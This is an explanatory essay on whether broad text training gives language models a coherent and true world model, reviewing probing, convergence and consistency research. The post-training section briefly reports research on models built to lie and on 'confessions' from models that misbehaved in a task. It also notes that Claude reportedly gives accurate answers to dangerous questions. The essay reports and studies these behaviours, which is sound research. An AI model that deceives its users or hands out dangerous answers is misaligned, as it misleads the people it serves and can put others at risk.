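# Whether broad training gives AI models a coherent and true picture of the world, and why this is hard to test

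## What exactly is claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, including books, journals, web pages and forum arguments. Much of that text is wrong, and parts of it contradict other parts. Some writers and researchers nevertheless think that training on such broad material gives a model one coherent picture of the world, that models from different developers end up with much the same picture, and that errors have less influence on it because they do not fit the rest. If this is right, a model tends towards the truth even though nobody sorted the true sentences from the false ones.

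Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a popular version of the argument in *AIs Want to Be Honest*, around the start of June 2026. (The essay is undated, but oook.info's *June 2026 AI links* (2026) lists it above the heading for 2 June.) He starts with how science works. Scientists accept a new finding only if it fits what they already accept, including in other fields, so a theory in biology cannot contradict physics. The result is a web of facts that support one another. A body of shamanistic lore may be internally consistent, he writes, but scientists still reject it because it conflicts with everything else.

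According to Kelly, a model trained on the journals and textbooks maps this web, and facts supported from several directions gain weight in it. In his example, every textbook, map and novel that mentions the matter gives London as the capital of England, so that fact becomes strong and can then help to weigh others. A falsehood fits poorly because it conflicts with the facts around it. Kelly calls the resulting pull an "attractor", meaning a pattern to which a system tends to return.

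The London example contains two mechanisms: repetition (many sources say the same thing) and fit (the statement agrees with other statements about parliament, railways and the royal family). Both favour the same answer for London. They favour different answers when a great many people repeat a falsehood, and the essay gives no rule for which should then decide the answer.

Kelly concedes that the gradient, his word for the model's lean towards some answers, "is consensus". That lean favours the truth only where most sources are right. He also concedes that the bias towards truth was not inevitable, and that teams of engineers and philosophers worked deliberately to produce it. He credits the decline in hallucinations (fluent statements that a model makes up) partly to engineers who used other models to check the first one's output. So some of the reliability he observes comes from later work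 on the product rather than from the web of facts.

Kelly's remaining evidence is weaker. He points out that engineers struggle to stop Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from giving accurate answers to dangerous questions, and he takes this as a sign of a bias towards truth. But developers train assistants to be helpful, and such an assistant will give usable instructions whether or not it has a general bias towards truth.

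### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After the words "The capital of England is", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "London" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "London" a probability of 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more text.

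The loss does not measure truth. If the text had read "Manchester", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "Manchester". Suppose that seven texts in ten answer a question correctly, three in ten give the same wrong answer, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two groups. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. This frequency matching involves no preference for the correct answer. Hargadon (2026), in the blog post *Truth and AI*, bases his case against trusting models on this feature of training. He argues that truth enters "only sideways", to the degree that true statements are also common, stable and consistent in the data.

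A model trained to predict text may learn more than how often words occur. *LLMs and Beyond*, an article in the newsletter AI Prospects updated in June 2025, distinguishes the training objective from what the training produces. What people write next depends on what they know and what they mean to say, so training a program to predict their writing pushes it to model the thinking behind it. Even Hargadon grants that models build internal representations that generalise beyond anything in their training text.

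A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes internally for an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. AI Prospects gives 4,096 as a typical length, the one used in Meta's Llama models. A list of that length marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, often called the latent space, and one can measure the distance and direction between two points. State Library Victoria's *Latent Space*, a glossary entry for general readers, describes it as a mathematical map on which similar items are close together. A model's conceptual geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among its representations of different concepts.

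Nobody can read such a list by eye, so researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one property from the representations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements that people have labelled true or false, runs them through the model, records the vector for each and fits a formula that predicts the label from the vector. If the formula also works on new statements, the vectors contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers. The formula may also rely on something that only correlates with truth in that sample, such as how often a statement appears in print.

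Everything so far concerns the initial learning from text. In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward some of its answers over others, until a predictor of text behaves as an assistant. They can reward honesty, among other things. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, built models that lie, meaning that they state what they believe to be false, and compared ways of making them honest. The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general anti-deception data. Willison (2026), on his weblog, quotes a proposal to have models produce a second output, a "confession", rewarded solely for honesty. A model that misbehaved in the main task could then admit it without losing the reward from that task.

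Post-training makes it harder to infer the effects of broad training from a finished assistant's behaviour. When Claude gives a correct and candid answer, the cause may be the breadth of its training text, the later rewards for candour, or both. Kelly's observations of Claude cannot show which.

His title adds a second difficulty, because being honest is different from having true beliefs. An honest model reports what it believes, which may be false. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates this with an imaginary model, LatGPT, trained on vast amounts of church text. When asked about heliocentrism, LatGPT reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope's announcements and answers that the theory is false. This answer is honest, so rewarding honesty would not correct the error.

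### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training on broad text gives a model a coherent conceptual geometry.
2. Models that different groups train separately arrive at the same geometry.
3. This geometry is the structure of the world, and not only the structure of the text that people write about it.
4. Errors fit the geometry badly, so training gives them less weight than it gives correct statements.
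5. What a model holds therefore inclines towards truth.

In step 5, a model "holds" a claim if it gives that claim high probability however the question is worded. The supposed effect in step 4 is filtering, which can be measured. In the earlier example, where seven in ten texts are right, a model that filters gives the correct answer a probability above 0.7.

No single author needs to hold all five steps. Kelly argues for steps 1, 4 and 5. He expanded on step 1 a few weeks later in *Latent Space as a New Medium* (July 2026), where he compares a language model to a small zip file that contains all human knowledge. Boing Boing's *The billion-dimensional map hidden inside every AI model* (2026) sums up his picture as a map on which every idea has its own address and every quality is a direction of travel. Steps 2 and 3 come from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung,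 Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Reality here means the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, that is, which events occur and how often they occur together.

Huh and colleagues separate the claim that all successful networks represent things in the same way from the further claim that this shared way reflects an underlying reality. Other authors accept only the first claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a common semantic structure across models but calls the further, Platonic claim unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a strong reading, on which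 they are recovering the structure of reality itself. It concludes that the hypothesis as it stands does not support the strong reading.

Kelly does not discuss step 3, but his argument depends on something like it. If true facts all support each other, as he writes, then a complete set of truths is coherent. But his argument needs the converse, that whatever fits the largest coherent structure in the text is true, and this holds only if the text's main structure matches the world's. His comparison with science makes this gap hard to see, because scientists also run experiments. A finding that fits badly can survive if the measurements keep supporting it, and Kelly himself says that scientists may have to revise older facts when enough anomalies pile up. Next-token training compares the model's predictions only with more text, not with the results of experiments. In another essay on his site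 The Technium, Kelly says that distilling the patterns in human writing yields some of the patterns of human thinking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people think, which includes their mistakes.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3. Even if a model's geometry mirrors the world, with London close to England and Paris close to France, the model could still match the frequencies of right and wrong answers in its data. Step 4 concerns the weight the model gives to statements, so filtering out errors needs a separate mechanism. The most promising candidate is that the model uses the same parameters for all its text. A correct statement that agrees with thousands of others can share the parameters that encode them, while an isolated error takes up extra capacity as an exception. Kelly does not spell this out, and he reports no measurement that would show it happening.

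Hargadon accepts much the same picture of training as Kelly but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if consensus drives the answers, models are reliable on settled questions and weakest on contested ones, where one side may simply be louder or better funded. He adds that people who catch a source lying discount everything else it says, whereas a model weights claims by how often they appear, so a prolific liar gains influence. He cites no experiment for that either. The two essays disagree about whether fit can outweigh repetition in training, which is an empirical question.

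One can also accept the early steps and doubt the last. AI Prospects states emphatically that concepts become directions in latent space, and it cites the work on convergence approvingly, but it also states that conventional language models cannot reliably distinguish well-grounded knowledge from speculation.

### Convergence, coherence, correspondence and truth-tracking

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four properties as one. A story about newspapers separates them.

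Inspectors close a bridge because of rust, but four newspapers rely on a press release that mistakenly attributes the closure to a collision with a lorry. Their first reports differ, but by Thursday all four say that a lorry struck the bridge on Tuesday night. The accounts show convergence, because they started out different and became alike. Each account also has coherence, because its details support one another: the lorry was too tall, the bent girder is at the height of the lorry's roof, and the driver was new to the route. But the accounts lack correspondence, a match with how things are, because no lorry came near the bridge. A reader could not find the mistake by comparing the four accounts with each other, however carefully.

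If a lorry had hit the bridge but the official who wrote the press release had only been guessing, the reports would be true, so they would also have correspondence. They still would not track the truth, because the newspapers would have printed the same thing if the cause had been rust. A fifth newspaper that sent a reporter to examine the girder would track the truth, because it would print "lorry" if a lorry had done the damage and "rust" if rust had. Tracking the truth means that one would hold a claim if it were true and would not hold it if it were false.

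Convergence is a relation between the geometries of separately trained language models, and one can measure it without knowing anything about the world. Coherence is the degree to which a single model's concepts and claims are consistent and support one another. Correspondence can apply to a model's geometry (step 3) or to its claims (step 5). A model can have one without the other, just as a map with accurate distances can still have a wrong label. Truth-tracking is the hardest of the four to establish. A model that correctly names the capital of England may just be repeating what most texts say, and to rule that out one has to find out what it would have answered if most texts had been wrong.

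## How does reading text give a model a geometry of concepts?

Step 1 of the argument is that training on broad text gives a model a coherent geometry of concepts. The evidence for this is good for dates and places, and a mathematical account published in 2026 explains much of it. The account uses only counts of how often words appear near one another, with no information about calendars or maps.

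### From word counts to vectors

Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of a and b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares that contain each word. If the two words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means they appear together more often than chance would predict.

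The table below gives invented counts for 400 word pairs, with the PMI (natural logarithm) in brackets.

| | snow | beach | meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 34 (0.53) | 6 (−1.20) | 60 (0) | 100 |
| February | 32 (0.47) | 8 (−0.92) | 60 (0) | 100 |
| July | 6 (−1.20) | 34 (0.53) | 60 (0) | 100 |
| August | 8 (−0.92) | 32 (0.47) | 60 (0) | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 240 | 400 |

"January" appears in a quarter of the pairs and "snow" in a fifth, so we would expect 20 pairs to contain both by chance. The table has 34, or 1.7 times as many, so their PMI is the logarithm of 1.7, which is 0.53. "Meeting" is the word that appears most often with every month, but its PMI with each month is 0, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

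Each row of PMI values is a vector. January and February are 0.29 apart, as are July and August, while January and July are 2.45 apart. The table doesn't pair January with February directly, but they are close because they appear near the same words. If Australians had written all the text, January would be associated with the beach and July with snow.

A real table is far larger. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, which gives every word a row of 25,000 entries. Programs such as word2vec, from 2013, learn much shorter vectors, typically of a few hundred numbers. They adjust the vectors until the inner product of two words' vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) comes close to the pair's PMI. Short vectors can't reproduce the whole table,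 so they keep the patterns that account for most of it. The result is a static embedding, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. A large language model instead computes a new vector each time a word appears, using the words before it.

### Why the months form a circle

Researchers had noticed that language models represent the months as a circle and the years as a curve. Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from one regularity in text, which they call translation symmetry. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are.

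Suppose a table lists the PMI of every month with every other month, and each value depends only on how far apart the two months are in the yearly cycle. Each row is then the previous row shifted one place around the year, and the main patterns in such a table are always waves. Because co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the gap grows, the strongest pattern is the slowest wave, which rises and falls once a year. It has a cosine and a sine component, and short vectors keep both. Apart from a common scale, month number *m* therefore gets the coordinates cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12). These coordinates place the twelve months on a circle, with January at (0.87, 0.50) directly opposite July at (−0.87, −0.50). Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve.

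The derivation also explains how a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, can read off a date or a latitude. If those numbers vary as waves of different lengths, a suitable weighted sum of them comes close to a straight line, so the probe recovers the year even though the years lie on a curve. Each extra wave improves the estimate, and in the proof the squared error falls roughly as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map, where *r* is the number of components the probe may use.

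The circle and the curve appeared both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The argument for maps is less rigorous because the proof assumes evenly spaced points, and the American states are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous states, the team instead computed the expected patterns numerically and found a qualitative match.

Karkada and colleagues then tried to disrupt the circle by resetting every month-with-month entry in the table to the value expected if months appeared together only by chance. Vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in a circle in the right order. (The team left out May because its other meaning distorts its vector.) Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach" and "hurricane", which go with August. These words carry enough information to recover the order of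 the months. When the team used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of seasonal words, the order was lost.

An earlier study, however, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, controlled word co-occurrence experimentally and found that direct co-occurrence was necessary for rebuilding a map. The two results may be compatible, because Karkada and colleagues tested deletion on months rather than places, and their explanation requires many helper words.

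The deletion experiment comes closest here to Kelly's picture of facts that support one another from several directions. A structure survived the loss of its direct evidence because the rest of the vocabulary also carried traces of it. But the same mechanism would restore a false structure just as well if enough other words carried traces of it.

### The geometry follows the text

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, attributes these shapes to the world. Months form a cycle in reality, the cycle leaves statistical traces in text, and training reproduces it in the model. This explanation seems right for months, but it requires a link from the world to the text and another from the text to the model, and Karkada and colleagues have explained only the second.

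Quirks in the text distort the geometry. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about those years. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, although a large language model corrects this when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month. Other distortions come from how a model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar representations. The strongest pattern in its representations of US states separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, and the team had to set that pattern aside to see the geography.

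In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) counted how often the names of cities occur together in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*. The counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. This produced a good map of a place Tolkien imagined, and there is no way to tell from the counts alone that Middle-earth, unlike France, isn't real.

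So an accurate map of Europe in a model shows that European geography shaped the text. Step 3 is whether the main structure of all text matches the world. Huh and colleagues prove that idealised learners recover a co-occurrence statistic of the world itself, but their proof depends on assumptions that belong to step 3.

### Maps and timelines inside large models

The best-known evidence for maps in large models comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which is older than this theory. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), had found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time, with the larger ones doing best. Gurnee and Tegmark used Meta's much larger Llama 2 models. They ran 39,585 place names from around the world through each model, recorded the vector at the last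 token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also fitted probes for places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, and the dates of artworks and news headlines.

They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). On names the probes had not seen, the largest model reached 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for death years, but only 0.36 for New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

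Gurnee and Tegmark's probe could have succeeded even if the model stored only which country a place is in, because the probe itself could learn where each country lies. To check, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they call weak evidence for a real map. They also found single neurons that respond to dates. Fixing one such neuron at different values in the smallest model changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. This is evidence that the model uses the date information, which the probes alone could not show.

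They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model" rather than only superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested that contrast by running the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which contain only such statistics. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years.

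Llama 2 is clearly better, but Barenholtz finds that its advantage comes mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every representation he tested ordered the places or people poorly. Much of the remaining gap came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Static vectors trained on individual Wikipedia articles avoid this problem because each article is about a specific place or person. They matched Llama-2-7B on death years and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on coordinates.

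These results make a successful probe weaker evidence that a model has a map in the ordinary sense. Much of the score could come from a list of countries with rough positions attached. The results don't bear on the neuron experiment, because Barenholtz leaves causal tests aside. Static embeddings show only the minimum that word associations can do. Whether the geometry is more than compressed word associations hardly matters for step 1, provided that it is coherent. It matters more for step 4, which requires a model to detect that a particular statement fits badly. A model that places a town in the right country but the wrong part of it has little basis for detecting that a text puts the town fifty miles from its true location.

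### Directions, curves and surfaces

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes relate to a wider idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. The idea goes back to static word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch formalised it for large language models in 2024. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition, under which a direction represents an attribute only if moving the model's vector along it makes that attribute more probable in the output. We can expect such directions because a model's last stage scores each possible next token by the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token, so shifting the context vector in one direction raises the scores of all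 tokens whose vectors point the same way.

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Many concepts also do not fit on a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found curved structures for time and space in Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 dated songs, books and films and 17,381 American places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Goodfire lists others, including colours on a surface ordered by hue, saturation and lightness, and words arranged by how well they rhyme with "door".

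Curves in a model's representations can matter when researchers try to change what it does. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next picture of a simulated car in a valley, and the model's representations of the car's position lay along a curve. When the researchers moved a representation along this curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hill, but when they moved it in a straight line between two points, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place. Boing Boing's summary of Kelly, in which every quality is a direction of travel, is therefore too simple. A linear probe can read a curved structure, as the wave derivation shows, so its success doesn't reveal the structure's shape.

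### How closely the concepts match human ones

Unlike months and cities, most concepts, such as furniture or fruit, have no known positions to compare a model with, so researchers compare models with people instead. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. The data record which items belong to each category and how typical they are, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

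The team took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used a standard algorithm to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, without showing it the human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and word2vec did about as well as many modern models. In one model the team tracked during training, agreement reached about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. These results suggest that models learn broad categories early in training, and that even small models can learn them without much processing of context.

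The models did much worse on typicality. The team measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated these similarities with the human ratings. BERT's correlation was 0.38, and most models of the kind that now powers chatbots stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at typicality than the input layer.

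Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance. Part of the efficiency result may come from the method, because the sorting algorithm picks groups with little spread around their centres, and low spread is one of the two things that improve the efficiency score. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it is based on vectors from open models and on one way of measuring similarity, so a model might still answer a direct question about robins and penguins as people do.

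Two studies of what models write also found large gaps between models and people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties, such as social or bodily ones, that 21 models and human participants gave for abstract words. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested models' judgements of which events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both measures of agreement with people (0.43 and 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

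A model's concepts can differ from people's without being wrong about the world. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so a model that ignores typicality has made no factual mistake. But human judgements are the only standard available for most concepts, and researchers have used them to confirm models' broad groupings but little of the detail within each group.

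## Do a model's concepts hang together when it uses them?

The circles and maps described so far show one kind of coherence, an orderly geometry in which related concepts have related vectors. A model could also be coherent by giving answers that do not contradict one another, or by using a single internal model of a domain, such as a calendar or a city, for every task in that domain.

Suppose that a model's vectors for the twelve months form a perfect circle. The model correctly answers that January comes two months after November, but when asked how many months it takes to get from November to January, it answers three. Its answers are inconsistent despite the orderly geometry, perhaps because it works out the first from the circle and the second from imperfectly memorised text. Another model might answer every such question consistently because it has memorised the answers one by one.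 It may still fail to name the third month of a financial year that begins in April, because its memorised answers don't come from a calendar that it can apply to a new task.

In step 4 of the argument, errors lose influence because they fit badly with the other things a model has learned. Orderly geometry isn't enough for this to happen, because an error can conflict only with facts that the model applies to it. If a model uses one version of a concept for definitions and another for examples, the correct definition may never count against a mistake in the examples.

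### Defining a concept and applying it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If models go wrong in other ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept. The team uses the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages, for cases where a model answers correctly without understanding the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

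The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The average "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The writing and editing figures are plain error rates, but the classifying figure is doubled so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The team supports its claim that people who understood the concepts would not fail like this with sample failures, not with scores from human participants.

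The researchers also tested for self-contradiction by asking a model for an example or a non-example of a concept and then asking it, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored 0.04 and 0.03. GPT-4o's answers therefore conflicted about a third of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2% of the time.

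A model that rarely contradicts itself may still have a concept wrong. The researchers judged that R1 failed 39% of the writing tasks, yet it was almost always consistent about its own examples. The two tasks were not identical, but R1 may well have applied mistaken versions of some concepts consistently. Its use of those concepts would then be coherent but wrong, as with the newspapers and the lorry.

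A model's consistency score on one test is also a poor guide to how it would do on another. In another procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been nearly the worst at recognising its own examples, but it did best here, scoring 0.36 on the same scale, while o3-mini scored 0.66.

### Good routes and a broken map

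To test whether an AI model has one internal model of a domain, researchers need to know all the facts about that domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, which have 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, only on routes, each given as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

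Making legal turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. The team's example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

Their stricter test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with one consistent map should allow the same continuations after both. Out of a perfect score of 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10, the altered-distance model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan,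 so random errors could not explain the distortions.

Detours also led the models to produce invalid routes. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

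The team ran a similar test on eight large language models of the time, using puzzles about where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could follow. It scored only 0.21 on this measure of consistency, and the best model scored 0.53.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model, although Vafa and colleagues had concluded that the route models' maps were incoherent. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's vectors whether the taxi was there. The model also uses this map to choose turns. When they altered the vector mid-route to encode a different intersection, the model took the turn that led to the destination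 from the new position in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection.

The model's weakness is keeping track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, which is called superposition. Late in a long route, with the destination still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the model can mistake it for another intersection and make a turn that would be legal there. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the two-routes test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The second score is still well short of 1, so this repair does not remove every failure.

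The same analysis supports the original verdict on the other two models. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% in the altered-distance model. Random walks cover the city more widely, so the comparison suggests broad data helps a model form a coherent map. The random-walk model also had about 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path model, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the altered-distance model had about 14 times as much and its map was hardly better. This gives some support to step 1, but every training route was correct, so the result does not show how a model would handle false directions.

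### Orbits without gravity

A model can also learn a correct description that serves only one task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planetary positions from ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation, which generated the orbits, also gives the force between a planet and its sun:

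F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need little further training to predict forces. The researchers gave the model they were testing the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

The researchers then trained the model on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

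*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the model received its data. The original team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 slices and made each slice a separate token. Neighbouring slices began training with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn which slices were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.86, which is too low for working out distances reliably.

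Liu and colleagues trained new models on the coordinates themselves. A model given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A model given only the last two positions represented the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). In effect, the first had learned Kepler's description of orbits and the second Newton's. The first model predicted orbits more accurately over long stretches.

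Both descriptions are correct for a single planet orbiting a sun. Training on prediction favours the description that predicts best from the available inputs, and that description may not help with other tasks. The evidence for the two descriptions comes from linear probes, so it does not show that either model would pass the original force test.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models the planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law is in many textbooks, so it was almost certainly in the models' training data. The models may have failed to connect the law to the task, or they may not have recognised that the numbers were forces.

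### Two networks that draw the same skull

Good performance can also hide how a network is organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software then varied them. The researchers trained the second by the standard method to reproduce that picture.

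Each neuron in such a network responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later layers build on it. Changing a single parameter can make the skull open its mouth or wink. The trained network is a patchwork, with symmetry appearing only at the output. Changing one of its parameters distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

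The researchers call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because a single concept is split into separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that standard training tends to produce this arrangement, including in large language models.

The skulls prove that two networks can give the same outputs with very different internal organisation, but they are weak evidence about how language models are organised. Each network had to learn only one picture, so the standard training did little to make it represent skulls in general as symmetrical. In a language model's training data, the same concept appears in a huge number of contexts, and sharing one mechanism among them may be the most efficient way to predict them all. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might unify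 a fractured concept, but they think the extra examples might also merely hide the fractures.

Their evidence from language models is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, although the numbers were the same. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed when asked to replace chosen words in a sentence. This second comparison is confounded because replacing words in a sentence, unlike replacing numbers in a list, can spoil the grammar.

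### Do more capable models contradict themselves less?

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on 350 families of questions. Each family contains an original question and logically related versions of it, such as one with a double negation added. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. But GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers within 86.6% of the families, and GPT-5.4-mini within only 60.3%.

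Some gap is expected, because a model has several chances to make an error in each family. If a model made independent errors on 1.1% of questions, about 95% of families with five versions would still be free of errors, but GPT-5.4-mini's share is far lower.

At equal accuracy, the larger model was more consistent. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% but did not improve GPT-5.4 overall, mainly because of questions about words such as "all" and "some". Without those questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 97.7%. o4-mini, an older and smaller reasoning model, scored 96.9% on the full set. More capable models are therefore not reliably more consistent, and training in step-by-step reasoning may matter more than size.

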